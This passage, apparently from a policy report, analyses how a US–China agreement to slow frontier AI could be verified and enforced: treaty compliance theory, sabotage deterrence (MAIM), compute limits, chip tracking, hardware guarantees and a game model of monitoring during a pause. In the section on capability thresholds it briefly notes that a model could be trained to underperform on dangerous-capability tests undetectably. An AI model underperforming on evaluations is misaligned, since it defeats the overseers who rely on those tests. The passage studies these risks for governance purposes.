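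The threat of chip restrictions works only while the violator can still buy chips. The United States already limits what China can buy, so China has less reason to fear new limits if it breaks an agreement. Washington could withdraw its permission for H200 sales to China, but China could keep using the chips it had already bought. China has little power to make the same threat, because the United States does not rely on it for advanced AI chips, so China would need a different penalty for an American breach.

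### What high compliance shows

Penalties may matter less than this analysis suggests. Governments seem to keep most of their treaties, although few treaties provide for punishment and governments rarely impose it. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about what this means.

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties, though they doubt that anyone could prove it. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan, and there is no obvious way to weigh the borders it respected against those it did not. They consider the assumption plausible for several reasons. Governments don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they usually follow the rules. An official who proposes an open violation has to persuade colleagues who routinely comply. States also don't have to join treaties that go against their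 interests.

On this view, states often break a treaty without deciding to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the country's economy may have changed. The remedies are better ways to settle disputes, financial and technical help, and more openness about what each state is doing. Chayes and Chayes add that a treaty can work without perfect compliance, as long as the parties find the overall level acceptable.

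Downs and colleagues, who call this approach the "managerial school", accept that compliance is high but dispute the explanation. They compare treaties to school orchestras. Suppose a school board cuts rehearsals and finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes than those in the next district. The board may conclude that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect someone to break. High compliance may therefore mean only that most treaties require little.

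Judging this requires knowing how deep a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For example, Chayes and Chayes note in a footnote that members of the international whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Barrett tried to separate the two sides of this dispute by assuming that every state keeps every treaty it signs. Large groups of countries still achieved little deep cooperation, because each country remained free not to sign. Barrett also found that a penalty strong enough to keep a member from leaving will usually keep it from cheating as well, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left.

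That second result depends on everyone seeing what everyone else does, which may not be true of AI. If A openly leaves an agreement, B can start racing at once, and A gets 1.0. If A stays in and cheats secretly, it gets 3.2 until B finds out. Between two AI rivals, secret cheating is therefore a greater danger than withdrawal, and a penalty that only deters withdrawal could be far too weak.

The historical record has not settled the argument. According to Downs and colleagues, cited by the political scientist Dai, the expectation of punishment helped sustain some arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, although the texts contained no formal penalties. So the absence of written penalties does not show that states expected no punishment. In a later review, Simmons observes that scholars still have only imperfect methods for separating a treaty's effect from states'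 reasons for joining it.

Each side of the dispute is probably right about a different kind of AI commitment. Management may be enough for an evaluation norm, which a government might fail to meet because it has too few skilled testers or does not know which incidents to report. A strict compute limit would require a government to give up something it badly wants, so the limit would need to be backed by a credible penalty. Years of compliance with testing rules would be weak evidence that the same governments would obey a limit on training.

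Openness helps on either view. Chayes and Chayes argue that the likelihood of being caught deters a state from cheating even without sanctions, because it can expect to gain less. In the formula above, early discovery lowers T and q.

### Pledges that developers can refuse

The freedom not to sign may have advantages. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied this freedom in a theoretical model of a race between AI developers. Pairs of teams develop AI in steps, about a hundred in the main example. At each step, a team can follow safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Teams tend to copy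 others that do better, so successful strategies spread.

Without pledges, the outcome depends on how likely a disaster is for a team that always skips precautions:

- Below about 33 percent, the teams do better overall if they all skip precautions, and that is what they do.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would do better if they all followed precautions, but skipping them spreads anyway.
- Above 78 percent, following precautions spreads without any intervention.

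Punishing every unsafe team helps in the middle range but does harm in the lowest range by slowing innovation that, in the model, is worth the risk. A regulator may not know which range applies.

Han and colleagues then let the teams make pledges before the race. A pledge to follow precautions takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team breaks its pledge, either an outside institution slows it down or the other team does, at some loss to itself. A team that never pledged faces no penalty. In the model, teams are safer in the middle range under this arrangement than under punishment alone, and they remain mostly free to move fast when the risk is low.

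Part of the reason is that the pledge is conditional. A team willing to be safe doesn't have to fall behind a rival that refuses, because it can skip precautions too. Governments could likewise make an AI agreement that binds neither side until both have joined.

The model makes punishment easier than it would be between states. A team can see a breach and respond at the next step, and with about a hundred steps to go, one breach seldom decides the race, so q, as used above, is close to zero. The teams also can't negotiate over whether to drop a penalty. A disaster ruins only the team that took the risk, so the model leaves out harm to everyone else, which is the main reason governments would want an agreement. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations as the outside institution, but neither could force the United States or China to slow down.

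### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that, even without a signed agreement, the great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project if they thought it was about to give the rival complete dominance. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If each side expects the other to disrupt any such project, neither has much reason to start one.

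The threat is meant to solve the problem of decisive breakouts. B would disrupt A's project while it is still unfinished, rather than try to punish A after it has won. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this makes MAIM different from nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. They argue that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who disrupted its project, because a project that is likely to fail is less attractive.

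*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI favours an international halt to frontier development. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the point at which a state would act. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and both must know where it is. The threatening state must also have the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh the rival's expected gain, and the rival's leaders must be people who weigh harms against gains.

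Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a red line at AI research done without human involvement, in which many AI systems design their successors. MIRI replies that companies automate their research gradually, so no single step may seem serious enough to justify an attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes.

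MIRI also finds the proposal's argument circular, because it relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think that a red line can be somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. But a foreign government might not notice that a laboratory had stopped needing its researchers, which would be much less obvious than a power grid failure.

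**Credibility.** MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, and an attack might reach only some of their computers. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress on both sides but didn't stop it. B would also have to be willing to risk a war, and it would be most willing when A was close to success and B had the least time left.

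Even reliable sabotage might fail to deter. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try. In this section's payoffs, A gets 3.2 if nobody stops its breakout and 2.5 if it restrains itself. The objection would hold if sabotage returned A to 2.5, because A would then risk nothing by racing. But A would have spent 0.8 on racing instead of 0.2 on pausing, which would leave it with 1.9, so sabotage would deter A only if it worked more than 54 percent of the time.

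Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection, and it might choose less dangerous methods if it knew which ones were most likely to provoke an attack.

**Protected projects.** A state that fears sabotage will try to protect its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if it can block cyberattacks and other limited measures, its rivals will have only missile strikes left to threaten, with a risk of nuclear war. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that security must fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists and other groups from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the project and interfere.

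Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting their projects in ways that others would see as a serious escalation. If a state did so anyway and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". But this does not answer the objection, because by then those steps might be military.

**Escalation.** Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race to superintelligence itself. They say states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that agreed warnings, limited first steps and inspections would make this less chaotic. Whether this is a good defence depends on the alternative. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, rate the risk of war as equally high under threats of sabotage and under a US race for dominance, but low under a coordinated halt. Threats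 of sabotage may therefore be no worse than an unrestrained race, but they are a poor substitute for an agreement that both sides would keep.

American policy experts are still exploring the idea. In August 2026, CNAS recommended that American policymakers hold an exercise on when and how Washington might step in to block a Chinese AGI project. It also warned that AGI might not arrive at a single, observable moment, which would make any red line harder to enforce.

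MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A rival could then see a breach more easily and would have more time to respond, but some of the benefits of advanced AI would come later.

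## What a compute agreement can check, and what checking costs

Governments can punish a breach only if they notice it. Chips are easier to monitor than research or intentions, because they are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. Most detailed proposals for halting AI development therefore limit computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper written for MIRI, contains a full draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government wants such a treaty today, but the draft shows what inspectors would have to do.

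### What the draft limits

The draft measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, which engineers call FLOP. It sets three limits:

- **10^24 operations.** The draft bans any training run above this. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24.
- **10^23 operations.** The draft bans further training above this on models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations. Anyone can download many of them, so a treaty can't recall them, but it can try to stop people from improving them much.
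- **10^22 operations.** Developers need approval for a run between this level and the ban. Below it, they can do as they like.

The proposed agreement limits computing power as a substitute for limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. It sets the limits low because nobody knows where the danger begins.

The draft also limits where chips can be. Governments must declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so breaking the ban with a cluster small enough to stay undeclared would be slow.

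### From declaration to inspection

Each government has 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them with the coalition's technical body. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. Governments update it at least every 90 days and ask permission 14 days before moving any chips. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this tracking is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, although China is building its own supply chain.

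Investigators look for undeclared clusters by comparing the register with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. They also interview technicians and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

A developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can examine copies of the model during training and order a pause.

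Inspectors also have to make sure that the chips aren't secretly doing something else. They can watch power use and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to see if they get the same result. Another option is to connect the chips with slow cables, which let them run a finished model but not train one, because with 2025 methods chips exchange far more data during training. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

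### Who decides that a state has cheated

The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a government can't excuse one by claiming a harmless purpose. Hiding sites from satellites and retaliating against whistleblowers are also breaches.

A government accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If doubts remain, the coalition's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The host has to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

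But the Council initially has only two members, the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its council vote to stop it.

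In practice, each government would decide for itself whether the other was complying, much as Telser's parties do. The draft allows for this by giving both governments everything the technical body learns. If either has credible evidence of a serious breach, it can take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes, and the Council reviews them afterwards. A veto would not fully protect a government that cheats, because refusing an inspection is suspicious.

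The terms for leaving are also hard to enforce. A state must give 12 months' notice and use that time to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that leaves in order to race has no reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and mention stronger measures, such as switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's chips.

### Finding what nobody declared

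*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks. Governments have to keep new chips from reaching undeclared sites, find the undeclared chips that already exist, and stop declared facilities from breaking the rules. The eight proposals it compares focus mostly on declared facilities.

They then ask when each measure stops working. As developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, a violator can use a smaller facility. The *enforcement breaking point* is the level of computing power below which a measure no longer works. The search for hidden facilities fails first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips and supervising declared ones should remain possible for some time. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few chip factories that matter, or cut the power to a declared data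 centre.

The table combines their findings with the training times that Scher and colleagues calculate.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A huge site that would be difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | A large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
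| 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellite detection stops working below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts of power. In one test, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

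The draft therefore bans training runs that a facility a tenth of that size could finish in 12 days. Its timetable also looks too optimistic. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but according to an appendix, registering clusters close to that size would take until the second year.

A government that hides a facility makes the search even harder. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Insiders could reveal such a facility, but small facilities have fewer insiders. The analysis doesn't cover how the United States and China would each check that the other was searching its own territory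 honestly, which may be the hardest part for two rivals.

### Why a fixed limit loses its meaning

Even perfect enforcement of the 10^24 limit would not stop AI from becoming more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after n years the limit would allow a model as capable as one that takes 3^n × 10^24 operations to train today. In a little over four years, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today without breaking the rule. If the yearly factor were six, it would take about two and a half years.

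To keep capabilities constant, governments would have to lower every limit at the same rate. The limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than a single chip by the third. In about two years, a dangerous run that now needs 100,000 H100s would need only 10,000, the size at which satellite detection stops working.

Recent figures suggest that this problem is already serious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used for training. Two of the proposals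 that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban only training runs above 10^27 operations. Those bans would have allowed most of the year's Claude models, which used less than a tenth of that limit, although developers might have needed a licence.

At the efficiency the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s could complete 10^26 operations in about four months. A state might therefore train a model close to the frontier in a facility that satellites could barely detect. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that the implications depend on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, unless it stole the results of someone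 else's.

Using AI is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. So if someone trains a dangerous model, more and more people will soon be able to afford to run it. The estimate doesn't measure training compute, since prices also depend on other factors, such as cheaper chips.

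AI progress is too uneven for governments to agree in advance on a fixed schedule for lowering the limits every year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to models that reason at length. The draft lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it.

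The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so inspectors could follow many of them but could easily miss a few people working on an unusual idea.

AI systems now do some of this research themselves. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. As that share grows, tracking researchers will reveal less. The 2025 draft assumed that existing models could not speed up AI research much. If they can, inspectors also have to monitor what finished models do, which is more intrusive than checking that nobody trains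 new ones.

### Limits on what models can do

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to stop or add safeguards. Better algorithms don't weaken this limit, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon crosses the threshold however little computing power its training used.

Some companies already name dangerous abilities in advance and test for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one method, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with or without a model's help. The difference in their success shows how much the model adds.

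As the basis for a treaty, though, such tests have serious weaknesses. They can show that a model is dangerous only once it exists. Satellites can't detect a model's abilities, so inspectors need access to the model itself. A developer could also train the model to do badly on the tests, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to detect this. The tests may also be getting too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing models partly by showing what the models can't do, and warns that few tests are still hard enough to show this.

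Outside evaluators struggle even when a company cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. Chinese inspectors at an American company, or American inspectors at a Chinese one, would probably see less.

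Other measures lie between computing power and capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan describes the plan, developers would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more capable without any change in its pretraining loss.

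Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies record what they use their chips for, so that auditors can see how much computing goes to making models more capable. They think companies could cheat the basic version too easily for it to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to show whether a company has slowed down, but the error would be far too large to verify a ban. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in under three weeks.

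### When inspection threatens security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that rivals seldom limit their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so, because inspections that show whether a state is complying can also show an enemy where that state's forces are and how to defeat them. Arms control is possible only if some level of inspection is intrusive enough to reveal cheating but not so intrusive that it endangers the inspected state. If no such level exists, both sides keep arming, even though both would prefer a limit they could trust.

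Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races: the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. Together, these account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

In Iraq, inspectors looking for hidden weapons wanted access to the buildings of the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. American officials later acknowledged that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. When American and British forces bombed the country in December 1998, their targets included those security services. Iraq therefore had reason to obstruct the inspectors whether or not it had weapons to hide.

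For much of the Cold War, Soviet leaders rejected inspections on their territory as spying. The first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, covered launchers that each side could count by satellite.

These cases are important, but they don't prove that security fears were decisive, because a government that intends to cheat also has reason to accuse inspectors of spying.

Inspections can weaken an agreement. Suppose, with the payoffs used earlier, that each state loses secrets worth 0.5 a year to inspections, and that inspections end if either state breaks out. The value of mutual restraint falls from 2.5 to 2.0, and the lowest δ at which a state complies rises from 0.32 to 0.55, so the agreement holds only between more patient governments. If the loss reached 1.5, restraint would be worth no more than a race. Inspections have to reduce the gain from cheating enough to offset this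 loss.

For AI, the most useful evidence is also the most sensitive. A developer's code and data show how to build its models, and an inspector who could copy the weights would have the model itself. The draft treaty forbids inspectors from taking data away, but they could still remember what they saw. The draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. This would make the treaty easier to accept, but it would also give a government an obvious place to cheat.

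### Missile factories and germ laboratories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that rivals can accept close inspection. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited former bases. For thirteen years they also kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country, where they could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them. They could not go inside, but missiles are big and have to leave by the gate, so each side could check the other without seeing how it built its missiles.

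The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and neither side still had the right under the treaty to send inspectors to settle the dispute. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the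 programme in 1992.

A laboratory is much harder to inspect than a missile factory, because its equipment can produce either vaccines or weapons. Governments spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft rules in 2001. It argued that they would put military and commercial secrets at risk and still fail to catch cheats, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

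A compute agreement would have to deal with some sites that are easy to monitor and others that are hard to find or assess. Chip factories, like missile plants, are few, and inspectors can track what they produce. A large data centre is easy to find, but it is hard to tell from outside whether its chips are training a banned model or serving customers. A container with a hundred chips, or a few researchers with a better algorithm, would be as hard to find as a secret germ laboratory.

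### Chips that check themselves

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is to have a device inspect and report only the result. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that handles everything going in or out. These processors could jointly certify that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact number, the code or the weights. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests this could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, even for AI in weapons, though it calls that use highly speculative.

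The second processor could also enforce rules. It might stop a large training run from continuing if the run has no licence or the model has not passed certain tests. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases the secret keys it uses to sign its reports. It could also make the AI chip useless by burning out tiny fuses inside it.

**Leaving the agreement.** The software on each device expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and the chip stops working unless its owner installs a new version. Every major participant has to sign that version, so no state can rewrite the rules for its own chips. A state can still leave by making chips without the device, but this would take time and give others a chance to react.

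The same rule would let any major participant shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a smaller group could extend the existing version. But if all the participants had just agreed on stricter rules, that group could secretly keep some of its chips under the old rules and claim that those chips were lost in transit. Worse, a state that had secretly broken the protection on its own chips could block any change to the rules that still bound its rivals. This risk adds to Aarne and Petrie's case for agreements that only verify compliance.

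The complete system does not exist yet. Its casing would have to withstand tampering by a government that holds the chips and has plenty of time to study them, and engineers know less about proving physical defences secure than about proving software correct. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the design. To reduce that risk, they could develop the system together or install two processors, one from each side, that have to agree.

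Factories would need supervision as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one device in every thousand for detailed testing. If the tests always identify a compromised device, this would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a batch of 100. A state would need many compromised devices to train a large model in secret, but one might be enough to steal a finished model.

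Even a perfect device could not distinguish every harmful use of a model from a legitimate one. If someone uses a model to search software for security flaws, the device can't detect whether they mean to repair or exploit the flaws. The device also does nothing about hidden chips that don't have it.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing chips secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years, and they saw no significant progress in the following year. If algorithms keep improving at the rate they assume, the computing power needed for a given model will fall by a factor of 9 to 243 in that time. Until such chips exist, verification would depend on inspectors inside the data centres, where they could also learn the most about a rival's AI.

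## How long a state has to answer a secret advance

Discovering a rival's hidden AI project helps a state only if it still has time to act. The response window is the time a state has to detect and answer a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive. Gan shows that this window shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply, because their stocks of chips keep growing while their models do not improve. At some point, the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating outweighs the benefit of the pause.

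### The pause in Plan A

Gan built the model to test proposals like Plan A, the subject of *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Development continues slowly until 2035, when the best systems match top human experts, and then stops until 2040. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread over perhaps a decade what might otherwise happen in one year.

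During the pause, each government would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), auditors would also work inside chip factories, and the two sides would account for at least 98.5 percent of all chips. The plan's creators give it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

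### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. This is close to the present gap between China and the United States, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts at about seven months. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. At first, diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

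If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. It therefore needs about 12 months to draw level, not six. Let G be the gap in capability, f the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a the speed of the follower's own research. If a stayed constant, the catch-up time would be

(1 / f) × ln(1 + fG / a).

But *a* does not stay constant. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times the computing power doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme that starts 24 months into the pause has four times the research speed of one that starts on the first day. It catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12, even though the gap between the two countries' models looks the same on both start dates.

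Growth in computing power drives this. If both countries froze their stocks of chips when the pause began, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of about 15 months on any date.

### When cheating stops paying

Gan then uses the window in a game between a leader and a follower. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. If the follower refuses, both race. If the follower accepts, each country pays ηm, where η is the cost per unit of monitoring, and then either pauses or secretly advances. Monitoring finds a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, so the chance of finding one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw).

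If the finding comes in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get R, the payoff from a race. If it doesn't, the cheat gets T, the payoff from an unanswered breakout. Complying brings C. A country complies if

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Subtracting R from both sides and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

The floor rises as the window shrinks. There is also a ceiling, because a country won't join if monitoring uses up everything it gains by not racing:

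m ≤ (C − R) / η.

With the payoffs used throughout (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0, S = 0.6), the floor is 0.383 / w. Gan sets η at 27, which puts the ceiling at 0.0556 findings a month. The floor and the ceiling meet at a window of 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, no level of monitoring is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough for the two countries to accept.

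All of this depends on a credible threat to restart. After a finding, the honest country gets R if it restarts and S if it keeps waiting, so it restarts only if R is higher. In the example, restarting recovers a half share of strategic control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. That exceeds the 0.6 in extra development costs and the 0.2 loss from added risk to the country's survival, so the country restarts. If it feared a race enough to keep waiting instead, the prospect of a finding would not deter cheating.

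Monitoring can deter cheating even if it usually fails. On the first day of the pause, it needs only a 32 percent chance of finding a secret advance in time. At that level, 68 percent of breakouts would succeed, but attempting one is still not worthwhile, because a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. But a government that fears defeat may not want to rely only on its rival's incentives. If both governments insisted on a 50 percent chance of detection, they would never sign, because under Gan's cost assumptions that monitoring would cost 1.56, slightly more than the 1.5 each country gains from the pause.

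### How long the pause holds

The table shows the agreement over the course of the pause. The payoff is what each country gets after paying for the least monitoring that deters cheating. This payoff has to be at least 1.0, which is the payoff from a race.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating | Supportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
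| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter each other, but neither would be willing to pay for it. Gan also reports how this date moves when one assumption changes at a time:

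| Change | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |
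| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |

Gan's example is a 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half of Gan's figure, the pause holds until month 31.8, when too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. If we extend Gan's equations to that length, halving the cost would be enough for only about the first three years. By the last months, the follower could catch up in little more than a month, and monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of Gan's figure for the pause to hold.

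However, the leader in Gan's example stops when AI can automate machine learning engineering, well before the level of top human experts at which Plan A stops.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Even if it is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost would make possible an agreement that, by Gan's formula, would last only about five months.

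If the two countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats takes the lead at once, and monitoring can't prevent that. An agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a six-month lead would settle the contest, for example, the agreement can't begin.

Pausing countries can also commit to the same safety research and verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, that cut raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The agreement gains more than six months if monitoring costs no more than before, but the gain disappears if checking the research makes monitoring 27 percent more expensive.

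### What the dates rest on

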